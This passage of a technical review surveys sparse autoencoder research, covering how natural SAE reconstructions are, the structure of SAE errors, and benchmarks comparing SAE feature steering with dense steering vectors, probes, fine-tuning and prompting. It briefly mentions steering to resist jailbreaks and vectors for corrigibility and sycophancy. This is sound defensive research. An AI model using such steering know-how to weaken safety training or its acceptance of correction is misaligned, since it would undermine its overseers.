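In another experiment, which bears more directly on naturalness, Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions, keeping their length the same. For real activations, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region an activation plateau. Random activations had no such plateau around them.

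They were testing a theory that models correct small errors caused by overlapping features. Heimersheim acknowledges a more mundane explanation, that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations are unusual. The test can help judge naturalness under either explanation, since a missing plateau suggests that later layers respond to an activation differently than to a real one. But the test is indirect, and according to the weekday study described earlier, low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of naturalness.

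*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) applied this test to activations assembled from SAE features. Simple collections of features did not behave like real activations. When the researchers chose features by their statistical and geometric properties, the strength of GPT-2's response to movement towards the synthetic activations was closer to that for real ones, but the synthetic activations still had no plateaus around them.

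An activation can therefore consist entirely of SAE directions, in realistic proportions by several measures, and still lack a property of real activations. This result doesn't apply directly to reconstructions, because an encoder selects their features to fit an actual token in context. It is more relevant to steering methods that combine features without checking whether they belong together.

### The dark matter of sparse autoencoders

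Engels and colleagues examined the error term itself, which they call dark matter. They tested how well a linear function of the original activation could predict the error. If $B$ is the best matrix for this purpose, the error splits into two parts (leaving out constants):

$$e = x-\hat{x} = Bx + n$$

Here $Bx$ is the linearly predictable part of the error and $n$ is the nonlinear remainder. If an SAE always missed one direction and reconstructed everything else perfectly, the error would be the activation's component along that direction, which a linear function can predict exactly. If the SAE missed a feature only when its value fell below a threshold, a linear function could not predict the error exactly.

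Engels and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the linear functions on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. The functions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. A separate linear function predicted the squared length of the error much better, explaining between 70% and 95% of its variance for most of the SAEs. So SAE errors are far from random noise, and the activation largely determines their size.

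Shrinkage accounts for only some of this. The reconstructions of the Gemma models' activations were about 10% too short, so part of the error pointed along the original activation. If the linear function had only corrected the length, its prediction would have had a cosine near 1 with the activation, but the actual cosine was around 0.5. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

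The nonlinear remainder is harder to remove. At the middle layers, widening the SAE at about the same L0 reduced the predictable part but left the remainder roughly constant as a share of the activations' variance, though this share fell slightly at some other layers. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. Allowing more features to be active at once did reduce the remainder.

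Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, choosing a case where the two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the nonlinear remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part. Features from the remainder also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the remainder contains fewer ordinary features that a larger SAE could learn.

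The nonlinear remainder still affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost predictive accuracy roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Per unit of size, the nonlinear remainder therefore mattered about as much as the predictable part, or perhaps slightly less.

They also tried to shrink the remainder by keeping the decoder fixed and searching for better feature values on each token. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. Using SAE outputs from the attention and MLP parts of the preceding layer helped more, explaining between 4% and 14% of the remainder, depending on which output they used. Some of the error that looks irreducible at one layer can therefore be recovered from earlier computations.

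The predictable part of the reconstruction error may tell us more about naturalness than the rest. If an SAE consistently misses the same subspaces, its reconstructions will vary too little along them. A single reconstruction might then look normal even though the distribution of reconstructions has the wrong shape. Adding the error back when steering avoids this problem.

### Measured distances for three interventions

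Grant and colleagues compared natural activations with activations edited by three methods. The first adds a mean-difference vector to change which entity a model associates with which attribute. The second replaces activations with SAE reconstructions. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new coordinates for activation space, some of which represent a chosen variable, and copies those coordinates from one run of the model to another.

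| Intervention | Model and layer | Activations in the sample | Natural activations it should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vector | Llama 3 8B Instruct, averaged over all layers | 4 token positions in each of 100 contexts | Those with the intended entity or attribute in that position |
| SAE reconstruction | Llama 3 8B Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 | The activations given to the encoder |
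| DAS | A 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama | 1,000 | Those with the intended value of the variable |

For all three, the edited activations were farther from the natural activations, by approximate earth mover's distance, than natural samples were from each other. Plots of the top two principal components also showed the two diverging. Grant and colleagues present this as evidence that divergence is common, and explicitly not as evidence that the methods are invalid.

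These distances don't rank sparse edits against dense ones, because the SAE distance is only reconstruction error, with no feature changed, while the mean-difference vector and DAS deliberately changed what the activation represented. If a researcher clamps an SAE feature and adds the error term back, the reconstruction error cancels, so the edit would not include the SAE distance measured here. A large clamp could still move the activation much further than reconstruction does.

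The layers and tasks also differed. Activations tend to have larger norms in later layers, which can increase absolute distances even when the relative error stays the same. A fair ranking would require steering the same concept at the same layer with a mean-difference vector and an SAE feature, choosing strengths that affect behaviour equally, and then comparing distances.

Grant and colleagues found that some of the divergence from DAS was unnecessary. When they added a penalty to DAS training for distance from the appropriate natural activations, small penalties reduced that distance without making the interventions less accurate. In a small artificial classifier, training only on closeness to natural activations lowered the earth mover's distance along the relevant features from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%.

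Across 30 training runs in artificial tasks, a larger distance during training was associated with lower accuracy on classes that DAS had not seen. Distance accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. This is some evidence that divergence is harmful in practice, but the runs used different training objectives, which could have affected distance and accuracy separately. The setting was also much simpler than a language model.

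### Comparison with a generative model of activations

An SAE can achieve low reconstruction error without modeling which activations are likely. Luo and colleagues compared SAEs with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic activations. The Fréchet distances below measure how far each set of activations is from 50,000 real ones. The sampling floor is the distance between training and held-out activations.

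| Language model | Sampling floor | SAE reconstructions | Best diffusion model's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 6.91 | 5.93 |

On Llama 1B, the diffusion model came much closer to the floor than the SAE did. Even its smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a distance of 0.68. The SAE had 0.1 billion parameters, so size may account for some of the difference. On Llama 8B, the advantage was much smaller, and the diffusion model's samples were still well above the floor. Luo and colleagues describe these samples as nearly indistinguishable from real activations, but the two-dimensional PCA plots support that description better than the Fréchet distance does.

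The comparison favors the SAE, because it starts from real activations and a perfect SAE would return them unchanged. The diffusion model starts from pure noise and has to produce activations that are realistic as a set but don't have to match any particular text. It can therefore get a low Fréchet distance without being able to reconstruct anything.

Reconstructions can have a high Fréchet distance even if the later layers can handle them. If an SAE made every activation 10% too short but otherwise reconstructed it perfectly, the Fréchet distance would be 1% of the activations' average squared length. Yet Gurnee found that changing only the length of activations had almost no effect on GPT-2's predictions. Some of the distance for SAE reconstructions could come from a similarly harmless difference, and some from the missing subspaces that Engels and colleagues identified.

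To measure effects on the language model's predictions, Luo and colleagues had to give the diffusion model information about each token. They mixed each standardised activation with an equal proportion of random noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. They then inserted the result into the language model and measured the added loss on 2,048 text sequences that neither method had seen in training.

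| Language model | Added loss with SAE | Added loss with diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base version | 0.198 | 0.051 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned version | 0.222 | 0.086 |

In the base model, a loss increase of 0.051 means that the correct next token keeps about 95% of its normal probability (geometric mean), compared with 82% for the SAE. Both methods were trained on the base model's activations, and both were somewhat less accurate on the instruction-tuned version.

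The difference in added loss depends partly on how much information each method has to work with. The SAE must reconstruct the activation from a small number of active features, while the diffusion model starts from a noisy version of every coordinate. Less noise would make the diffusion model's task easier, and with no noise it could return the activation unchanged. Allowing more active features (a higher L0) would likewise make the SAE's task easier.

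Luo and colleagues suggest that the SAE did worse because its sparsity constraint pushes reconstructions off-manifold. The Fréchet distances are consistent with this, but the diffusion model's distance is for samples generated from pure noise, not for the reconstructions used in the loss test. The SAE may instead have done worse because it lost more information about each token. To help separate these explanations, one could adjust the diffusion model's noise level and the SAE's L0 until both add the same loss, then compare the Fréchet distances of their reconstructions.

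## Reconstruction fidelity against control across dictionaries

Researchers also call an SAE a dictionary, after its list of decoder directions. A dictionary that reconstructs activations well won't necessarily steer well, because the reconstruction error cancels when a researcher clamps a feature and adds the error term back. Better reconstruction can then help only if it comes with better directions.

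### Ninety autoencoders compared

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and scored each one for interpretability and for steering. They trained the SAEs on activations from a middle layer of three open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. For each model they used five architectures, including ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k, at six sparsity levels, with L0 from about 50 to about 820. Every SAE had 16,384 features.

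To score a feature's interpretability, a language model reads 15 short passages that activate the feature and writes a description of it. It then gets 14 new passages, four that activate the feature and ten chosen at random, and uses the description to predict which ones activate it. The score is the fraction of predictions that are correct. The baseline is high, because a model that predicted no activations would usually get ten right and score 0.71.

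To measure steering, Wang and colleagues added each feature's decoder direction at six strengths and rated the output with the *AxBench* procedure. The judge checked the output for the concept given in the feature's description. Each SAE's two scores are averages over 100 of its features.

They then took every possible pair of SAEs, 4,005 in all, and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the result. Leaving out a correction for ties, it is:

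$$\tau = \frac{N_{\text{agree}} - N_{\text{disagree}}}{N_{\text{agree}} + N_{\text{disagree}}}$$

It equals 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The overall value was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs. The table's last column gives the correlations after Wang and colleagues selected features by their effect on the output, a step explained below.

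| SAEs compared | All tested features | Selected features |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| L0 about 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| L0 about 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| L0 about 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| L0 about 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| L0 about 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| L0 about 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Each sparsity level has only 15 SAEs, and among these rows only the correlation of 0.54 is clearly different from zero. The 15 SAEs come from three language models, so differences between the models could explain some of the correlation. Within a single model, the correlation before selection was 0.22 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.31 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.46 for Qwen.

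### Reconstruction and sparsity

SAEs with better reconstructions were slightly worse for steering. The correlation with steering was −0.20 for explained variance and −0.24 for a measure of how well the reconstructions preserve the language model's predictions, so in roughly 60% of pairs of SAEs, the one with better reconstructions steered worse. Both reconstruction measures had a stronger negative correlation with interpretability, about −0.4.

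Wang and colleagues attribute the result to SAE training, which optimizes for reconstruction but not for control. That would explain a lack of correlation, but not a negative one. Sparsity is a likely reason. An SAE that can use 820 features per token will usually reconstruct better than one limited to 50, but its features tend to be less interpretable. The correlation may therefore be negative because sparser SAEs steer a little better, with fidelity itself making no difference. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 would separate the effects of fidelity and sparsity, but the published correlations pool all 90 SAEs.

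In a smaller comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used feature steering to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Across 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at one layer, neither L0 nor the fraction of variance unexplained consistently tracked how well steering balanced safety against usefulness. The paper suggests that an SAE needs directions useful for the task, and these averages don't measure whether it has them.

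Both of these studies depend on ratings of text, but Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, measured steering as a change in a physical quantity. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from images and from a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Moving the map by 25 pixels cut the estimated brightness by 79%, although the image was unchanged. Kendiukhov then tried to restore the estimate by steering, with every edit rescaled to the same length. Fifteen dictionaries restored 26% to 75% of the loss, and 13 of them did worse than steering with a difference of means. Reconstruction quality again did not predict which dictionaries would work.

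Retraining a dictionary with a different random seed changed its result by as much as 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues had 90 SAEs, one for each combination of model, architecture and sparsity level. If seeds matter as much in language models, some of the differences between those SAEs come from chance, which would pull all the correlations towards zero.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, who steer by optimising feature values, ran a more controlled test of sparsity. They compared an SAE with an otherwise identical autoencoder trained with a penalty on squared feature values, which shrinks large values but sets few of them to exactly zero. While steering towards one class of text, they tracked how far the feature values drifted relative to the other classes. The non-sparse version drifted more for all three models and all three target classes, by up to 4.9 times. Sparsity made these edits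 more selective, but the drift was measured in the autoencoders' own features, so it doesn't establish that the steered text was better.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Many SAE features hardly steer at all, so an average over 100 features could hide what an SAE's best features can do. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for features that strongly change the model's next prediction. They gave the model the words "From my experience," and compared the probability of its most likely next token with and without the feature amplified tenfold. In their main version, the measure is:

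$$\Delta C = \log\frac{p_{\max}^{\text{before}}}{p_{\max}^{\text{after}}}$$

$\Delta C$ is −0.92 if the top token's probability rises from 20% to 50%, and 1.39 if it falls from 20% to 5%. A feature with a large value of either sign is a candidate. The measure depends only on how much the feature changes the prediction, not on the feature's concept.

The main competitor is the output score from *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which checks whether amplifying a feature promotes the tokens most associated with its decoder direction. These are the average steering scores, out of 2:

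| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tested features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The 52.52% average improvement over the output score that the paper reports is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features. Compared directly with the output score, the improvement in the table averages about 30%. Some of it may be luck, since Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

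After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell from 0.298 to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant among the most effective steering features. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because the interpretability score is still an average over 100 features, while the steering score now comes from only the selected ones. Selection also adds noise.

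In another test that bears more directly on the claim, they steered with only the most interpretable tenth of features. The steering score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen. Selecting for interpretability is evidently a poor way to find features for steering.

Even this result may partly reflect a bias in the benchmark towards vague feature descriptions. One of the paper's examples, a feature for the symbol π in mathematical expressions, has a perfect interpretability score and a steering score of 0. Another, described as "words related to actions or processes in various contexts", scores 0.57 for interpretability and 1.32 for steering. Nearly any sentence contains words for actions, but few answers to everyday instructions would mention π. A judge who looks for the described concept will therefore favour features with vague descriptions, which also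 tend to do badly on the interpretability test. The benchmark could therefore understate how well interpretable features steer.

If the training objective is at fault, one remedy is to change it. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) prunes features from a trained SAE and adds new ones trained with separate losses for reconstruction, interpretability and steerability.

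### Passing a dense vector through an SAE

SAEs can also help with steering when the direction comes from another method. A researcher might encode a dense steering vector with an SAE to find out which concepts it contains, then remove the unwanted ones. Early attempts had mixed results. In one, the reconstructed vectors were much worse than the originals at tasks such as making a model translate English into Spanish.

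Mayne, Yang and Mahdi investigated why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024). Their main example is a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They computed it from 340 pairs of prompts at layer 14 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and encoded it with a Gemma Scope SAE.

Mayne and colleagues found that a steering vector lies outside the SAE's training distribution. It is much shorter than an activation, so the encoder's bias terms outweigh it. To demonstrate this, they encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts. Four of its five most active features were also among the top five for the corrigibility vector, with similar values. The top feature had a value of 95.04 for the corrigibility vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

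Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Activations have components that are present whatever the text is about, and the encoder's constants are tuned to cancel them. For the top feature, this component is strongly negative, and the encoder adds 86.20 to offset it. A steering vector made by subtracting one average activation from another lacks the shared component, but the encoder still adds its constant.

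The other problem is that a steering vector can decrease a feature, while an SAE's feature values can't be negative. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, so the vector should have negative amounts of about half the relevant features.

A small example shows how this produces a wrong answer. Suppose feature A has direction $(1, 0)$ and feature B has direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and the encoder measures an activation's length along each direction and sets negative results to zero. Texts with the concept have the activation $(1, 0)$ and texts without it have $(3, 0)$. Feature A is active on both and feature B on neither. The steering vector is

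$$v = (1, 0) - (3, 0) = (-2, 0),$$

which is simply −2 units of A. The encoder gets −2 for A and sets it to zero. For B it gets $(-0.8)(-2) = 1.6$. Decoding gives $1.6\,(-0.8, 0.6) = (-1.28, 0.96)$, so the SAE represents "less of A" as "more of B", although B was never active on any of the texts. Steering with this reconstruction would also push the activation upwards, which the original vector did not do.

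Mayne and colleagues found a real case like this. One feature was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the steering vector pointed away from it. The SAE gave that feature a value of zero and activated another that was rarely active on either set of prompts. The cosine similarity between the two features' directions was −0.82.

Their proposed remedy is to encode the activations first and subtract afterwards, as FGAA does. In the example, A's value goes from 3 to 1 and B's stays at 0, so the difference is −2 units of A, which is correct. In general, decoding the difference between average feature values gives

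$$\sum_i (\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-})\,d_i = v - (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-}),$$

where $\bar{e}^{+}$ and $\bar{e}^{-}$ are the average error terms on texts with and without the concept. Errors common to both groups cancel, but any part of the error that varies with the concept is lost. That part could be substantial, since Engels and colleagues found that SAE errors depend systematically on the activation.

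Other researchers have changed the SAE instead. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a small SAE on steering vectors, so they are no longer unusual inputs. It also omits the decoder's constant term, so every reconstruction is a combination of learned directions alone. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, so one feature can represent a concept and its opposite. The paper reports that its method steers at least as well as a difference of means and reconstructs more faithfully than ordinary top-k SAEs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed less faithfully than ordinary top-k SAEs on a small language model and a vision model, possibly because of differences in training.

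### Refining a dense vector

Methods from 2025 avoid replacing the dense vector with its reconstruction. They keep the vector and use an SAE to correct it.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, call their method SDCV. It scores each feature by how far its average value differs between texts with and without the concept, relative to its variance, and selects the top $k$. It multiplies those features' values by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, leaves the other features unchanged and adds the error term back. It then computes a difference of means or a probe from the modified activations. For a difference of means, the result can be written exactly, with $K$ as the set of selected features:

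$$v' = v + (m-1)\sum_{j\in K}(\bar{z}_j^{+} - \bar{z}_j^{-})\,d_j$$

Despite its name, SDCV keeps the whole original vector, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and only makes the noise a smaller share of the total.

Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts, including sycophancy, political leaning and the sentiment of product reviews, with 50 prompts for each. They measured how much steering increased the share of responses that showed the desired behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, SDCV raised the average increase from 19.0% to 25.7% for difference of means, and from 9.7% to 18.7% for probes. In Gemma-2-2B the gains were smaller, from 9.0% to 10.0% and from 6.7% to 10.3%, respectively. The abstract gives a range of 4 to 16 percentage points, but the Llama results also include a gain of 2 points, or one response out of 50. SDCV added two settings to tune, $k$ and $m$, with up to 35 combinations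 for each concept on Llama.

SAE-RSV, the method of Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, selects features by meaning instead of statistics. It is designed for small datasets, in which irrelevant differences between the examples may not average out. It starts from a CAA vector and lists the features that are more active on the positive examples. GPT-4o-mini reads each feature's description and decides whether it is relevant to the target behaviour. The method then searches the rest of the SAE for features whose descriptions resemble the relevant ones, and combines three vectors:

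$$v' = \alpha_1 v - \alpha_2 v_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{useful}}$$

With 50 training pairs per behaviour in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model classified an average of 104 features as irrelevant and only 7.6 as relevant. The search added another 10.4. Over five behaviours, the average success rate was 37.6% without steering, 45.6% with CAA, 46.4% with fine-tuning and 56.4% with SAE-RSV. On sycophancy, SAE-RSV with 10 training pairs matched CAA with 1,000. Tuning the settings separately for each behaviour may have inflated SAE-RSV's gain, but on corrigibility none of the 25 reported combinations of $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ did worse than CAA.

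The method of Morise, described earlier, doesn't start from a dense vector. It builds a new one entirely from decoder directions, so nothing outside the selected features survives. It measures the gap between a feature's frequencies in the starting and target datasets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$j = H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the feature's frequencies in the two datasets, and $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The divergence gives more weight to rare features, so a rise from 1% to 11% counts about five times as much as a rise from 45% to 55%.

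Morise compared the method with SDCV on seven types of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives, in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. Each method was scored by the share of 200 generated questions that a judge assigned to the intended type, considering only settings that kept the format nearly perfect. At layer 20, the two methods were practically equal, averaging 86.5% and 85.8%. At layer 31, Morise's method averaged 94.6% and SDCV 88.4%, but about three quarters of that gap came from questions about scope. Asking for the intended type in the prompt averaged 82.0%.

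### Telling noise from signal

Each of these methods splits a steering vector into a part it emphasises and a remainder. The remainder is noise if removing it leaves steering at least as good, and signal if removing it makes steering worse. A method could discard some signal and still improve steering overall by adding more signal elsewhere, so its gains don't prove that the features it downweights are noise.

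SAE-RSV separates the effects of the two corrections most clearly, because it tests each one alone. Subtracting the noise vector raised the average success rate by 3.6 percentage points, or 9 responses out of 250, while adding the useful features raised it by 7.2 points. Missing signal therefore appears to have been a bigger weakness of these CAA vectors than noise.

But the 3.6 points may not come only from removing noise. The method weights each irrelevant feature by its average value on the positive examples, not by how much it contributes to the steering vector. Suppose a feature averages 5.0 on positive examples and 4.9 on negative ones. It contributes only 0.1 to the CAA vector but has a large weight in the noise vector. Subtracting the noise vector can leave a negative amount of the feature, so steering suppresses the feature instead of leaving it unchanged.

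Zhao and colleagues ran the reverse test by amplifying features outside SDCV's top $k$. Success generally fell as they increased the amplification, so the selected features did carry more of the signal. But in some cases performance stayed about the same, and they suggest that some of the supposedly noisy features were relevant. Liu and colleagues also found that lower-ranked features can help.

Descriptions can also make useful features look irrelevant. In a separate experiment on resisting jailbreaks, a simpler version of the method had the best overall safety scores of the methods compared. Morise examined the ten most influential features it selected. Four responded to dangerous content or to phrases that signal compliance or refusal, and the other six to general conversational phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". A filter based on descriptions would probably have discarded those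 six. Morise did not test the vector without them, so their contribution is unknown.

A decisive test would steer with the discarded part alone, and then compare the refined vector with the original vector minus a random part of the same length as the discarded one. Both comparisons need edits of equal length, because subtracting or amplifying features changes a vector's length as well as its direction. A refined vector may also work better because it keeps activations closer to natural ones, but the published comparisons measure only success, relevance and fluency.

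## Head-to-head steering benchmarks

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared SAE features with dense vectors, fine-tuning and prompting on hundreds of concepts in their benchmark, *AxBench*. SAE features steered worse than a simple difference of means, and prompting beat both by a wide margin. Two later papers replied that SAE features steer much better when researchers choose the right ones.

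### The AxBench results

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B (at layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (at layers 20 and 31), using 500 concepts per layer. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with labels written by language models. Each concept was the label of one Gemma Scope feature, and the SAE method steered with that feature.

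This way of matching concepts to features helps the SAE in one respect, because every concept has a feature labeled with it. But if a label is wrong, the SAE method steers towards something else, while the other methods still learn the right concept from 144 short texts, half of which contain it.

The benchmark also tests detection, or how well a method's scores separate texts with the concept from texts without it. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The steering scores use the 0-to-2 scale described earlier. All the figures are averages over the layers tested.

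| Method | Detection | Steering | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (trains a small edit to activations) | – | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | – | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
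| SAE feature, matched by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| SAE feature, chosen from the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Difference of means beat SAE features, but both methods failed most of the time. The scoring rule implies that at least 76% of responses scored zero with difference of means and at least 83% with SAE features. The two methods were nearly tied at layer 31 of the larger model, where difference of means won 52% of the time.

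ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, had an average score more than twice that of difference of means and more than three times that of the SAE features. It learns one direction per concept, trained both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the example responses. At test time it adds a multiple of that direction to the activations, which is the same kind of edit the other two methods make. Much of their weakness must therefore come from the directions they used.

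The table also shows that a good detector can be a poor steering vector. Linear probes were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAE features. When Wu and colleagues used the example texts to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

The difference-of-means baseline was probably weaker than it could have been. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained the concept, while Gemma itself wrote the ones without it, in response to a different mix of instructions. The resulting vector therefore includes differences in model style and instructions as well as the concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a newer evaluation that uses the same benchmark concepts, instead pairs two responses to the same instruction, so the instruction's effect tends to cancel.

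Clamping SAE features averaged only 0.088, about half the score for adding the decoder direction, although the two edits should be almost identical at high strengths. The clamping formula printed in *AxBench* may explain the gap. It subtracts the encoder's raw output, before the constant and threshold are applied, when it should subtract the feature's current value. The raw output can be far from zero even when the feature is inactive. Mayne and colleagues, for instance, found a feature whose constant was 86. If the code follows the printed formula, many of the edits had the wrong strength, and the result is poor evidence against clamping.

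### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in May 2025 with *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They argue that researchers usually choose features by the texts that activate them, but a feature that responds to a concept won't necessarily make the model write about it. They distinguish "input features", which mainly track the input, from "output features", which directly influence the next words.

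To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues list the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction would promote most if the model converted it straight into token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they give the model the words "In my experience," and amplify the feature. They take the highest-ranked token on the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and calculate:

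$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}, \qquad P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma. The factor in brackets is therefore close to 1 for any token the model is at all likely to choose, so the output score is in effect the rise in probability of the token the feature most favours.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, which responds to the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strength had no visible effect on the topic, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". When the strength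 was too high, it repeated "hair".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of both Gemma models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, while features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often made the model produce words that accompany the concept, such as "lenses" for a "contact" feature.

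The output score will be higher for features that promote particular words than for those that work through later layers. A feature for sarcasm might change a whole reply without making any one word likely after "In my experience,". A low output score doesn't necessarily mean that a feature can't steer, since the Golden Gate Bridge feature came from a middle layer of its model, and Gemma's middle-layer features tended to score low.

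In their first test, Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in the steered text. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is nearly circular, because both measures reward a feature for promoting the same tokens. A more independent test used the benchmark concepts on Gemma-2-9B:

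| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as published in *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, filtering the features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, compared with unfiltered features in the same rerun. The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement from filtering, but that figure compares the filtered features with the scores published in January. At layer 31, most of the improvement over the published score was already present in the rerun without filtering.

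Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because it used different instructions or because model judges are unstable. The rerun also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini to rate the texts, and it matched the instructions to the concept's genre, so a mathematical concept came with a mathematical problem. It averaged each rating over a concept's responses and then took the harmonic mean, whereas the original benchmark takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. With identical ratings, averaging first can raise the final score but never lower it.

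Filtering also limits the averages to concepts whose features pass the threshold, which may be easier ones, while the published scores for ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all 500 concepts. This weakens the abstract's claim that filtered SAE features match supervised methods. The output score still seems useful. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier, selecting features by output score raised steering scores by 71% to 80% in three models, with selected and unselected features tested in the same way.

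*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) supports the idea that activations are a poor guide to effects. It compares a coefficient used to find features with the measured effect of steering with them. In four sets of results, the coefficient had the opposite sign to the effect for 21% to 50% of feature-task pairs, and it was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect. The test used very weak steering, which changed answer probabilities by less than 0.1%, so the test doesn't show how often such features fail at ordinary strengths.

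### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's machine-written labels with tags that users had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including biology, cooking, law, physics and sports. A post about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

They treat each SAE feature as a simple classifier that predicts a tag if the feature is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. To score how well a feature matches a tag, they use a version of the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

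$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

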